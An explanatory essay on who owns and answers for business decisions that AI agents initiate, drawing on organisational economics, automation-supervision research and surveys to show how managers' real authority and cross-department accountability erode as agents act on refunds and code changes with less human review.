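# Who owns a decision that an AI agent initiates: managerial authority and accountability in organisations

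## What it means to own a decision, and what changes when an AI agent starts it

In an organisation, the owner of a decision is the person or body that must answer for it and has the power to change or stop it. Managers used to make many everyday business decisions case by case, but organisations now hand some of that work to AI agents. These systems plan steps and use tools to take actions, whereas an ordinary chatbot only gives answers. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines them similarly, as software systems containing one or more AI models that operate within an environment and take actions in it. A language model that can explain a returns policy can also pay a refund once a company connects it to the payment system, and with other connections it can set prices, write to customers or change records.

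Errors can then reach customers before anyone has looked at them. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes a large US retailer where an employee used AI to automate customer emails. Because the instructions contained a mistake, the system wrongly notified over 18,000 customers of refunds and cancellations, all in less than six hours. The story comes from a vice president at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, so the details deserve some caution, but the pattern of software acting thousands of times on one person's instruction is easy to recognise.

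Economists and lawyers also use "agent" to mean a person who acts on behalf of someone else (the principal). The classic theory of how firms make decisions is about these human agents, but it is still the best place to start.

### The four steps of a decision

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) tried to explain why large companies survive even though the managers who run them bear little of the gain or loss from their decisions. ("Ownership" in the title means the shareholders' claim on the company's earnings, not ownership of a decision.) They begin by dividing a decision into four steps.

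A customer returns a broken kettle to a shop that uses no AI. *Initiation* means making a proposal, as the clerk does by suggesting a refund. *Ratification* means choosing which proposals go ahead, and here the service manager approves the refund before any money moves. *Implementation* means carrying out what was approved, so the clerk pays the refund. *Monitoring* means measuring how well the people who decide have performed and rewarding them accordingly. At the end of the month, the manager goes through the clerk's refunds, and the result counts in the clerk's review.

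The same person usually initiates and implements a decision, and Fama and Jensen call these two steps decision management. Ratification and monitoring make up decision control. Management and control are kept separate for practical reasons. The clerk has seen the kettle and talked to the customer, and passing that knowledge upwards would take time, so it makes sense to let the clerk start the decision and carry it out. But the clerk does not pay for the refund, so somebody else should take part in controlling the decision. In a large company, superiors at every level ratify and monitor what their subordinates initiate, up to the board, which does the same for top managers' major initiatives. Auditors apply a version of this separation when they recommend that an employee who handles billing should not also receive or record customers' payments.

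A manager has never needed to start a decision to own it. In large organisations, more junior staff normally start decisions, and replacing a clerk with an AI agent does not by itself change this arrangement.

Some firms leave management and control with the same people, and Fama and Jensen expect a different safeguard there, which is that those people bear the results. The owner of a corner shop decides on refunds alone and pays for them. In law and accounting partnerships, small teams make most of the decisions about their own cases, and the partners share the liability and the profits. An AI agent fits this arrangement badly. It can make and carry out a decision alone, but it has no money at stake and no career, so the part of monitoring that consists of reward has no effect on it. A manager can do little more than tighten its limits or switch it off. This is an inference from a theory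 about people, and it may not fully apply to AI agents. As *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out, the standard works on decision rights largely predate modern AI systems and do not consider an organisation in which one of the decision-makers is an AI model.

### Rights, authority and who answers

A *decision right* is the recognised power to make a certain kind of decision within an organisation. If the shop lets senior clerks grant refunds of up to $50, they have a limited decision right. *Formal authority* is the official right to decide or to overrule. The service manager has formal authority over refunds if she can reverse the ones a clerk grants.

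*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the outcome. Real authority goes to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. For example, top executives often rubber-stamp the projects that their divisions propose. The executives keep the right to refuse, but a superior who knows little about the projects does better to accept a proposal than to choose blindly, so the divisions largely settle what the company does. An AI system can end up in the same position as the divisions. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off.

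*Accountability* is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences inside an organisation or before a regulator. A service manager who must explain to the finance director why refunds ran over budget, and who loses part of a bonus over it, is accountable. *Liability* is the legal duty to compensate for harm or to face a penalty for it. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its website chatbot's false statement to a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking, as IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business* recounts. Liability and accountability can fall on different parties. The ruling did not establish which of the airline's employees, if any, should have to explain the chatbot's answer.

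Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation assigns authority and responsibility, and therefore accountability for the outcome, as well as dividing up a task. They intend their framework to cover both human and AI delegates. It seems easy to give an AI agent authority, since a company only has to grant it permissions, but it is harder to see how the agent could be accountable. Luciana Rousseau of the staffing company Morson Group argues in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* that an AI system may occupy a role but cannot own the consequences that come with it. If accountability includes bearing consequences, her argument is stronger, and some person or body has to be accountable in the AI agent's place.

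### What an AI agent may decide, and how independently it acts

A company gives an AI agent authority through a *mandate*, meaning the goals, limits and permissions that apply before the agent acts. An *exception* is a case that the agent passes to a person to settle.

Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, warn against confusing authority with autonomy. Authority determines which decisions an AI agent may make, while autonomy is how independently it makes them in practice. Suppose two shops each authorise an AI agent to handle refunds of up to $200. One agent asks a clerk to confirm every payment, and the other pays at once. Both have the same authority, but the second has much more autonomy. An AI agent can also have a good deal of autonomy and hardly any authority, as when it sorts incoming complaints into folders all night with nobody watching.

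Feng and colleagues define autonomy slightly differently, as the extent to which an AI agent's makers *designed* it to work without the user's involvement. The two definitions usually agree, but they differ when a shop installs a confirmation screen and the clerks click through it without reading. The agent's autonomy is then low by design but high in practice. Working out who owns the refund requires knowing both how the agent was designed and how the clerks use it.

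The design definition is useful because it makes clear that autonomy is a choice. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can set it separately from capability. A very capable AI agent may have to consult its user before every action, while a less capable one may run alone on a simple, well-defined task. More autonomy also doesn't always improve results. Trumpler and colleagues tested their measure of autonomy in a simulation of the beer distribution game, in which members of a supply chain order stock from one another, and found only a weak link between autonomy and cost. More autonomy helped members further up the chain but hurt those nearer the customer. Whoever chose an agent's level of autonomy is therefore one candidate for owning what follows.

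### Three arrangements

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts newer scales for AI agents by whether they grade the agent's task performance, the agent's role towards the user, or the user's role towards the agent. Feng and colleagues' scale is of the third kind, with the user's role moving from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. A coarser division, based on which steps of the decision people still take, is enough for questions of ownership.

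| Arrangement | Initiation | Ratification | Implementation | Monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI agent recommends | AI agent | A person | A person | People |
| The AI agent acts after approval | AI agent | A person, case by case | AI agent | People |
| The AI agent acts alone and people monitor | AI agent | No one, for the single case | AI agent | People |

The finer scale fits only roughly. As Feng and colleagues define the roles, an approver signs off on consequential actions and helps when the AI agent gets stuck, which means that many smaller actions go through without approval. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

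All three arrangements are in use. Among the managers in the survey for Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), 35% had AI suggest or draft while people decided, 48% let it act once a person had approved, and 17% let it act on its own with monitoring or spot checks. (The figures come from a Vietnamese press account of the study, Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*)

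In the second arrangement, unlike the first, the AI agent implements the refunds, but a person still ratifies each one. That person may approve it hastily, or know less about the case than the AI agent's summary suggests, but they can still be asked about the decision. In the third arrangement, nobody ratifies the individual refund. Someone approved only the mandate, in advance and for a whole class of refunds, which makes it hard to say who owns the decision to grant any one of them.

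Shops have long let clerks pay small refunds without asking, so a refund that no manager approves is not new. But the clerk is a person who made the decision, can explain it, and may lose their job if it was a bad one. When an AI agent pays the refund instead, no person is involved at the point where the decision is made.

Monitoring is then the only means of control, and it may come too late. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, points out that someone can still step in after a wrong recommendation, whereas a wrong action may already have changed a customer's account or committed the business to an expense. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the features of a task that should govern how a company delegates it, and they ask for stricter safeguards for actions that nobody can undo, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider. They also note that monitoring may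 be continuous, periodic or triggered by particular events. The choice matters less for a payment that takes seconds, because even continuous monitoring is likely to catch a mistake only after the money has gone.

### A refund that nobody saw

A retailer's AI agent might read customers' complaints, pay refunds of up to $200 by itself and pass larger claims to the service manager. The $200 limit is part of the agent's mandate, and the larger claims are exceptions. The agent therefore works under two arrangements at once, because only the larger claims need a person's approval.

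Several parties are involved in each payment. Finance bears the loss when a refund is wrong, IT runs the connection to the payment system, and the risk team sets the fraud rules. An outside company supplies the AI model and is therefore the *provider*, the party that builds or supplies an AI system. The retailer is the *deployer*, the party that uses the system in its own work. Fama and Jensen distinguish between delegating a decision to several people jointly, as with a committee, and dividing it into parts that go to different people. The retailer has delegated its refund decisions in parts, perhaps without planning to.

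Now the AI agent refunds $140 for a jacket. The customer bought it too long ago to qualify and never sent it back. ITWeb describes a nearly identical case, in which everyone is content until finance finds the mistake. The sum is small, but the limit applies to each refund separately, and ITWeb warns that many small refunds can add up to a large loss. Five hundred refunds like this one would cost the retailer $70,000, and the service manager would not have seen any of them.

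Business leaders disagree about who should be responsible when AI is involved in a decision. In the Wharton survey of more than 1,000 leaders, according to Entrepreneur, about a quarter said the employee using the AI should answer for a serious AI error, another quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team. Around 10% chose the vendor, and about as many were unsure. The research company GWI asked UK business leaders about decisions that AI had informed. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* reports that 34% called the responsibility shared, while 23% chose the organisation, 22% the AI provider and 20% the employee. Both surveys measured opinions about who should answer and do not show who did in any actual case.

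There are five proposed answers to who owns the refund. According to ITWeb, the owner should be a named manager who understands the refund process and has the authority to approve what the AI agent may do. A second answer is that service, finance, IT and risk own the refund together, since each has a part in how refunds go out or what they cost. Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware told ITPro that an executive who approves an AI agent's role answers for that design, while an employee who reviews an exception answers only for the decision they are actually able to make. This comes close to saying that ownership follows control. Jerry Caviston, who runs the data company Archive360, places accountability with the organisation that deploys the AI agent, which is roughly what the tribunal decided in Air Canada's case. The last answer is that no one owns the refund, because no person meets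 the usual conditions of responsibility for the harm, a situation known as a *responsibility gap*.

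## How managers move from deciding cases to supervising and handling exceptions

The service manager who never saw the $140 refund may once have decided every refund herself. Companies seldom take that work away from managers all at once. In *Managers are unprepared to lead a human-agent hybrid workforce*, Andrew Reece expects some companies to drift into the change as AI moves from suggesting actions to taking them and human oversight shrinks mainly to handling exceptions. Reece works for BetterUp, a coaching company that could benefit from the claim that managers are unprepared, but the drift he describes seems plausible at the retailer.

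While the business is small, the manager *decides each case*. She reads the complaint, looks up the order and pays or refuses, so she knows the reason for each decision.

As complaints increase, the retailer introduces an AI agent that reads them first and proposes a refund with a short summary. The manager now *approves proposals*. She still approves every payment, but unless she opens the original complaint, she is judging it from the agent's summary.

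The retailer lets the agent pay refunds of up to $200 without her approval, because she approves nearly all the small ones and customers dislike waiting. She now sees only the exceptions, which are larger claims and any others the agent flags as unclear. She loses touch with ordinary claims because she spends her days on the oddest ones.

Eventually a clerk takes over most of the exceptions, and the manager sets limits and reads reports. She decides whether the refund ceiling should be $200 or $150, and each week she checks the number of refunds and the total paid. Gartner's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Manager Oversight* describes a similar job, in which managers verify an AI agent's objectives, rules and constraints, evaluate its output and act as "auditors, troubleshooters and escalation points".

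The manager can overrule a refund at each of these stages, so her formal authority never changes, but she knows less and less about each individual case.

### How a busy manager loses real authority

Aghion and Tirole built a small mathematical model around their distinction between formal and real authority. A superior and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. The superior has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability e. Anyone who fails learns nothing.

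If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposed. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The subordinate's real authority is the probability that he decides the outcome, (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the superior is informed and e is the probability that the subordinate is.

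Suppose the AI agent is informed about 95% of refunds (e = 0.95) and the manager has time to look properly into 16 proposals a day. E is then 0.8 when 20 proposals arrive each day, but only 0.04 when 400 arrive.

| | 20 proposals a day | 400 proposals a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager is informed, E | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| AI agent has real authority, (1 − E)e | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Neither is informed | 0.01 | 0.05 |
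| Proposals the AI agent effectively settles | about 4 | about 365 |

The manager works as hard as before and keeps her right to refuse, yet the AI agent now settles nine refunds out of ten.

Volume is only part of the explanation, because the superior in the model also chooses how much effort to spend investigating each case. Her gain from being informed is (1 − αe)B, where B is the value to her of her own best option, α is the share of that value she can expect when the subordinate's favourite goes ahead instead, and e is the probability that the subordinate is informed. If α is 0.9, her gain falls from 0.55B when e is 0.5 to 0.145B when e is 0.95. A better-informed AI agent therefore gives a sensible manager less reason to check, even when she has few cases to handle.

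Urgency has the same effect. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior spends less time investigating a project that will soon lose its value, and that she approves it without looking if she trusts the subordinate enough. A service manager is in a similar position when a customer is waiting in a chat window.

An informed superior may also let a minor matter pass because she wants a reputation for intervening only in important ones, which Aghion and Tirole distinguish from rubber-stamping. Both produce the same approval log, so an auditor who counts how rarely a manager refuses refunds can't tell whether she has lost control or is using it sparingly.

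### Where an AI agent does not fit the model

The subordinate in the model gets a private benefit, such as better career prospects, when his favourite project goes ahead, and he works harder when his boss is less likely to overrule him. Overloading the boss can therefore help the firm. Aghion and Tirole find that the firm always does best by giving superiors more subordinates than it could otherwise justify, as a credible promise not to stifle initiative. But an AI agent doesn't investigate a complaint more thoroughly because the manager is busy. Overloading her saves the retailer some of her time but produces none of the extra initiative that makes overload worthwhile in the theory.

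Ignorance is also fairly harmless in the model because a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing. But an AI agent can misread a receipt and propose a payment as fluently as when it is right, so the 5% of cases in which neither party is informed may end in a wrong refund.

In discussing overload, Aghion and Tirole also assume that subordinates' tasks are independent. But one AI system handles all 400 refunds, so a single misreading of the returns policy can affect dozens of customers on the same day.

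The concept of private benefit also has to be adapted for AI agents. An agent instructed to keep customers happy may pay out more readily than the finance department would like, and α can represent that difference. The central result holds despite these problems, because it depends on who has the information and not on what motivates the agent.

A variant of the model covers the stage at which the agent acts first and the manager reviews afterwards. Under what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the subordinate needs no prior approval, but the superior can reverse what he has started at a cost. She does so only when the loss is bigger than the cost. If recovering money from a customer takes $50 of staff time, the manager will pursue a wrong $180 refund but leave a wrong $30 one alone, even if she finds it and has the right to reverse it.

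### Managing by exception

Firms often have good reasons for showing managers only the unusual cases. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Garicano (2000) shows that when it is hard to match problems with people who know how to solve them, it makes sense for production workers to learn the common or easy problems and for specialised problem solvers to handle the rarer and harder ones. The specialists then spend no time on routine work.

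*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents to this theory. It quotes Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, who wrote in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

In their model, a worker with knowledge z solves the share z of problems alone and takes the rest to a solver. Each request uses up a fraction h of the solver's time, even if the solver turns out not to know the answer. A fully occupied solver can then support n workers, where

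h × n × (1 − z) = 1

Each worker in the model handles one problem per period, so at the retailer n can stand for the number of refund cases in a day. Say the AI agent settles 96% of them, which makes z = 0.96, and each exception takes the manager six minutes, or one-eightieth of an eight-hour day. Then n is 2,000. If the agent improves to 98%, n doubles to 4,000. When the agent already settles nearly all cases, a small improvement greatly increases the number for which one manager is nominally accountable.

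Ide and Talamàs also find that total output is higher when AI agents can work autonomously than when they can only advise people. This helps explain why a company might not want to stop at having people approve the agents' proposals. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful and human time is scarce, so every case handled without a person frees time for other work.

In the model, whether people solve AI agents' hard cases or take their own to an AI system depends on how much the agents know. When AI agents know about as much as ordinary workers, the most knowledgeable people support the agents, and some former workers become problem solvers, like the clerk who now handles the retailer's exceptions. When AI agents know as much as the solvers, people with less knowledge do routine work and take their hard cases to an AI system, and some former solvers return to routine work.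 A clerk who follows an AI system's advice on a difficult refund is still handling the case but may have little real authority over it.

The theory ranks everyone's knowledge on one scale, so a solver knows everything that a worker knows and more. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption. Its model gives each problem two dimensions, and a person or an AI system must know enough in both to solve it. An AI agent might know the return terms of 30,000 products, while the service manager knows how fraudsters behave. Passing a case to her adds knowledge that the agent lacks, so together they may solve a case that neither could solve alone. But she may understand some of the cases she receives less well than the agent does, and she may miss an error about product terms if she checks its work.

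### Ten errors a day

In Ide and Talamàs's model, a worker who can't solve a problem asks for help, and if no help comes, the only loss is that nothing gets produced. An AI agent can get a case wrong without any sign of difficulty, and then nothing prompts it to pass the case on.

Suppose the retailer handles 1,000 refund cases a day and the AI agent passes 4% of them to a manager. If each of those 40 exceptions takes six minutes, the manager spends four hours a day on them. If the agent gets 1% of the other 960 cases wrong, it makes about ten errors a day that no manager sees, or about 2,400 over 250 working days.

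She could spend her other four hours checking cases that the agent has already settled. At six minutes each, she could check 40 a day, and if she chose them at random she would find an error about every two and a half days. Checking all 960 would take 96 hours a day, or twelve full-time people. Random checks are still worth making because they give her a rough idea of the error rate after a month or two, but they leave nearly all the individual errors uncorrected.

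The number of exceptions is a poor substitute for such checks. If an agent used to refer 4% of cases to its manager and now refers 2%, the manager's workload halves, but the agent may have become better at hard cases or may have stopped detecting them. Gartner recommends setting confidence thresholds in advance, below which the agent hands over the case, but these catch only the errors the agent makes with low confidence.

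### How many AI agents can one person watch?

A manager can check on each AI agent in turn instead of waiting for exceptions. Robotics researchers have studied how many machines one person can supervise this way. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work without a person's attention. Olsen and Wood related the number of robots one person can operate at once, called the *fan-out*, to how long a robot stays active and how long each interaction takes.

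A simple version of the estimate follows from counting. Imagine that a person can leave an AI agent alone for 27 minutes and that each check takes 3 minutes. After checking one agent, the person has time to check nine others before returning to it, which makes ten in all:

number supervised = time a system can run alone / time each check takes + 1

Ten is a ceiling because it assumes that the agents need checking in perfect rotation. In practice, two will sometimes need checking at once, and one has to wait. If both times vary at random around their averages (following the exponential distribution, a common choice in queueing theory), each agent waits about six minutes on average for its check. Seven or eight of the ten are then working at any moment, on average, compared with nine under perfect rotation. A manager who wants shorter waits has to supervise fewer agents. She also needs a moment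 to remember what each agent was doing. If that adds a minute and a half to every check, the ceiling falls from ten to seven.

Even these figures may be too high. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, tested the two most common fan-out models and found that both overestimate how many robots people manage. They argue that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can work by itself with how long a person believes it can. The same confusion is likely with AI agents, and it may be harder to correct. People can see when a robot is stuck against a wall, but a wrong refund looks like any other refund, so a manager may believe for months that a weekly check is enough.

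Few managers supervise ten identical agents. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues used a related measure, neglect tolerance, to work out which combinations of robots one person could handle. The advisory firm Gartner applies similar reasoning to offices. A manager whose eight employees each rely on several AI agents has much more to oversee than eight people, so Gartner tells companies to assess the number and autonomy of the agents before giving a manager more people.

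### What people do when they supervise AI agents

The best evidence comes from programming, where AI agents are most common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions with the company's AI models, including sessions in its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval before each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

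Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic thinks users change strategy as they gain experience. Newcomers approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the difference, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

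The Decoder's caution seems right. Many interruptions had nothing to do with catching a mistake. About a third supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17% came because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and 7% came because the user had enough help to carry on alone. The figures also don't measure how many mistakes users missed in the 91% of turns they didn't interrupt. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

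Claude Code also raised exceptions itself. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to request approval or confirmation. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

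Among businesses and developers that build on Anthropic's models, some human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people may be least involved in the tasks that have the most to check. Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions, and the figures exclude any human review that took place later in a customer's system.

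*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when there are more proposals than people can review. It followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in, so the review is a form of ratification.

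By April 2026 the volume of pull requests was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, and AI had written about 90% of them, according to the company's own labels. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an automated AI reviewer examined 84%, up from about 19%. On these figures, the number of changes that no colleague looked at grew roughly ninefold.

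In the remaining human reviews, the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled. This resembles Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a fixed amount of attention is spread over more proposals. The match isn't exact, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say.

He and colleagues found that developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes after human review declined. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two. Perhaps much of the earlier review was unnecessary, or perhaps these measures failed to pick up the damage. He and colleagues see evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that their measures miss many defects and long-term maintenance problems. The firm was also unusually keen on AI and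 put no cap on spending for the tools, so its experience may not be typical. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go in without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer look at.

Open-source projects show a similar decline, at least for some contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. Among contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many AI agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already well below 80% before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests, so AI agents can't account for the whole gap. AI-written changes overall had a somewhat lower review rate than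 other changes, but that difference disappeared after weighting by contributor.

*From Asking to Doing*, by Wharton Human-AI Research, summarises a study of OpenAI's coding platform Codex. A growing group of heavy users ran three or more AI agents at once and spent more of their own time directing and reviewing. The share of active users with at least one reusable set of instructions, which lets a workflow run without fresh directions each time, rose from about 5% to nearly 27% in a few months. Whatever their job title, such users are coming to resemble managers who set limits and read reports.

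### Do managers need new methods?

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale*, written with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), asked an international panel of AI experts from universities and business whether holding agentic AI accountable for its decisions and actions requires new management approaches. Of the panel, 69% agreed and 25% disagreed.

Those who agreed mostly pointed to speed, scale and unpredictability. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered Bank argued that companies built their old methods for systems that move at a human pace, and that errors can now go unaddressed without automated monitoring. Jai Ganesh of the technology company Harman International wanted companies to define which decisions an AI agent may make, what data it may use and when it must hand a case over. Companies have such rules for human workers too, but often leave them to the judgment of the worker and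 the manager. For an AI agent, somebody has to write the rules down with specific numbers, which are hard to get right.

Ben Dias of the airline group IAG disagreed, arguing that managers have always delegated to people whose thinking they can't fully predict, and that they stay accountable by setting clear boundaries, watching outcomes and monitoring where appropriate. He sees an AI agent as a new kind of team member. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai said that society already governs fast, complex and opaque systems such as nuclear power, algorithmic trading and aviation. He suspects that calls for new oversight models are often a way to avoid naming one accountable person. Steven Vosloo of UNICEF objected to the idea that software can be accountable, because the people who make and deploy it answer for it.

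Hardoon and Ganesh discuss how to supervise an AI agent, while Shah and Vosloo discuss who answers for it, so the two sides are partly answering different questions, and a company could reasonably accept both arguments. On supervision, the majority has the better case. Shah's examples come from industries with elaborate control procedures that ordinary customer service has never needed. Dias's method of watching outcomes works well when bad outcomes come to light, as they often do when a customer doesn't get a refund that is due, but a customer who gets $140 by mistake is much less likely to complain.

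## Why ownership blurs across departments and when the stakes are high

In the Wharton survey, no single answer to the question of who should be accountable for a serious AI error got much more than a quarter of the responses. The survey is part of *The Adaptive Advantage*, a study by Wharton Human-AI Research and the market research firm GBK Collective. Knowledge at Wharton published it in October 2026. The full sample was 1,416 leaders and employees of US companies, according to the press release, Wharton and GBK Collective's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026).

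The autonomy of AI agents can't fully explain why ownership blurs. For 83% of the managers in the study, a person still decides or approves, yet nearly half the leaders did not name the employee or the manager, the people most likely to approve, as responsible. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh, study co-author Jeremy Korst told Bloomberg that when he asks senior leaders who is responsible, they most often reply that they have never thought about it.

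Other surveys give different answers, partly because their questions and respondents differ. PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026) draws on a survey of 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries. Startups Magazine's *UK companies lack accountability on AI errors* reports the results of a 2025 survey of 2,025 workers, about half of them in the UK, by Asana, which makes work-management software. Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026) covers a survey of 1,001 senior IT executives in the United States. Workato, which commissioned that survey, sells a platform for controlling AI agents, so it gains from executives' worries about them.

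| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wharton and GBK Collective | Over 1,000 business leaders | Who should answer for a consequential AI error? | Employee, manager and risk team about 25% each; vendor about 10%; unsure about 10% |
| PwC | CEOs and security and risk leaders | Where does accountability for AI governance and risk sit? | Head of information or technology 29%; AI leader or AI function 26%; head of information security 17% |
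| Asana, as Startups Magazine reports it | Workers in the US and UK | Who is accountable when an AI agent fails? | End user 20%; IT 18%; the agent's creator 9%; no one or don't know 39% |
| Workato, as Estado de Minas reports it | Senior IT executives in the US | Who would take the blame if an AI agent broke policy, exposed data or harmed a customer? | IT leadership about 75%; the vendor less than half as many |

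The answers conflict less than they seem to because the questions differed. PwC asked about an ongoing role, so a chief information officer can be accountable for AI governance while someone in customer service is accountable for a particular wrong refund. Wharton and GBK asked who should be held accountable, while Workato's executives predicted who would be.

A split result also doesn't prove that any one company is confused, because each could have a clear rule that differs from other companies' rules. If a quarter of companies always held the employee responsible, another quarter the manager and another quarter the risk team, their leaders might give exactly the answers in the Wharton study.

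Asana's results are better evidence of confusion inside companies, because 39% of the workers said that no one was responsible or that they didn't know who was. A third didn't know whom to contact about a problem with AI, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*. Only 12% of organisations had clear agreements about which tasks belong to people and which to AI. Workers may not know about arrangements higher up, so these figures could overstate the problem.

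The Workato survey suggests that the department blamed for AI agents is often not the one that knows most about them. Three in four IT executives expected their own leadership to take the blame, but six in ten agreed that IT had never formally approved most of the AI agents in use. A similar share said that IT knew less about how these agents worked than staff elsewhere in the company did.

### Roles that people exercised at handoffs

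Companies had to divide up responsibility for shared decisions long before they had AI agents, and many do it with a *responsibility chart*. The chart lists tasks down the side and people or departments across the top, and a letter in each box shows the role. In the common RACI version, R (responsible) is whoever does the work, A (accountable) is the one who answers for it, C is anyone to consult beforehand, and I is anyone to inform. The usual rule is that each task has exactly one A.

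Paul Rogers and Marcia Blenko, consultants at Bain & Company, divided decision-making into five roles in *Who Has the D?* (2006). One person *recommends* a course of action. Others give *input*, which the recommender may take or leave. Some people must *agree* and can block the recommendation. A single person has "the D", the right to *decide* and commit the company, and others then *perform* the decision.

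Rogers and Blenko expected trouble where a decision crosses from one function to another. Their example is the British department-store chain John Lewis, whose buyers cut the range of salt and pepper mills, expecting to sell more. Sales fell because store staff had also cut the shelf space. The company then gave the buyers the authority to decide how much space each kind of product received, while store staff could object and reopen the question. Sales then rose above their old level.

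The retailer with the refund agent could have drawn up such a chart for late refunds, which are refunds on purchases past the 30-day return window. Before the retailer used the agent, a clerk filled in a form that showed the purchase date. If the purchase was past the window, the form went to finance and then to the service manager.

| Role | Who held it before | What remains when the AI agent handles the case |
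| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommend | Clerk | The agent reaches a conclusion but proposes it to no one |
| Input | Warehouse, on whether the item came back | A stock record, if the agent looks it up |
| Agree | Finance | A $200 limit on each payment |
| Decide | Service manager | No one, for the single case |
| Perform | Payments clerk | The agent pays |

Finance and the service manager still have their roles, but they exercised them when a case reached them. The AI agent now goes from complaint to payment in seconds without sending the case to anyone, so finance has no chance to refuse. The $200 limit is a poor substitute for finance's veto because it stops large payments, whereas finance objected to late ones.

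Departments also learned what the others were doing through the handoffs. Without them, a department may learn of a decision only from its consequences. Entrepreneur describes a case in which a marketing employee's faulty instruction led an AI system to offer a flagship device at an 85% discount, and the customer-service team spent weeks dealing with the aftermath.

Rogers and Blenko's five roles correspond fairly well to Fama and Jensen's steps of initiation, ratification and implementation, but none covers monitoring. That hardly mattered when someone ratified every late refund. When an AI agent acts alone, monitoring is the only control left, and a company that relies on its old chart may have nobody assigned to do it.

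### Rules without an owner

Automation can't be the whole explanation either, because ordinary software has crossed departments for decades without causing this much confusion. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) point out in *Redrawing the AI Map* that conventional information systems handle much of the governance of decisions. Approval workflows enforce policy, permissions encode authority, and exceptions go to someone accountable. The retailer's old refund form did all of this. It applied finance's rule every time it sent a late claim to finance, and anyone who wanted to change the rule had to request a change to the form.

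An AI agent can take its rules from a few sentences of ordinary language. Hydari and Muzaffar use the term *rule debt* for the burden that builds up as a company's decision rules move into such instructions. The rules have no formal owner, version history or record of tests. Nobody monitors the agent's behaviour for drift or compares the instructions with official policy. The company remains responsible for the resulting decisions but has lost the controls that used to come with its software. As with a financial debt, the burden comes later, when somebody has to find, test and reconcile all these rules.

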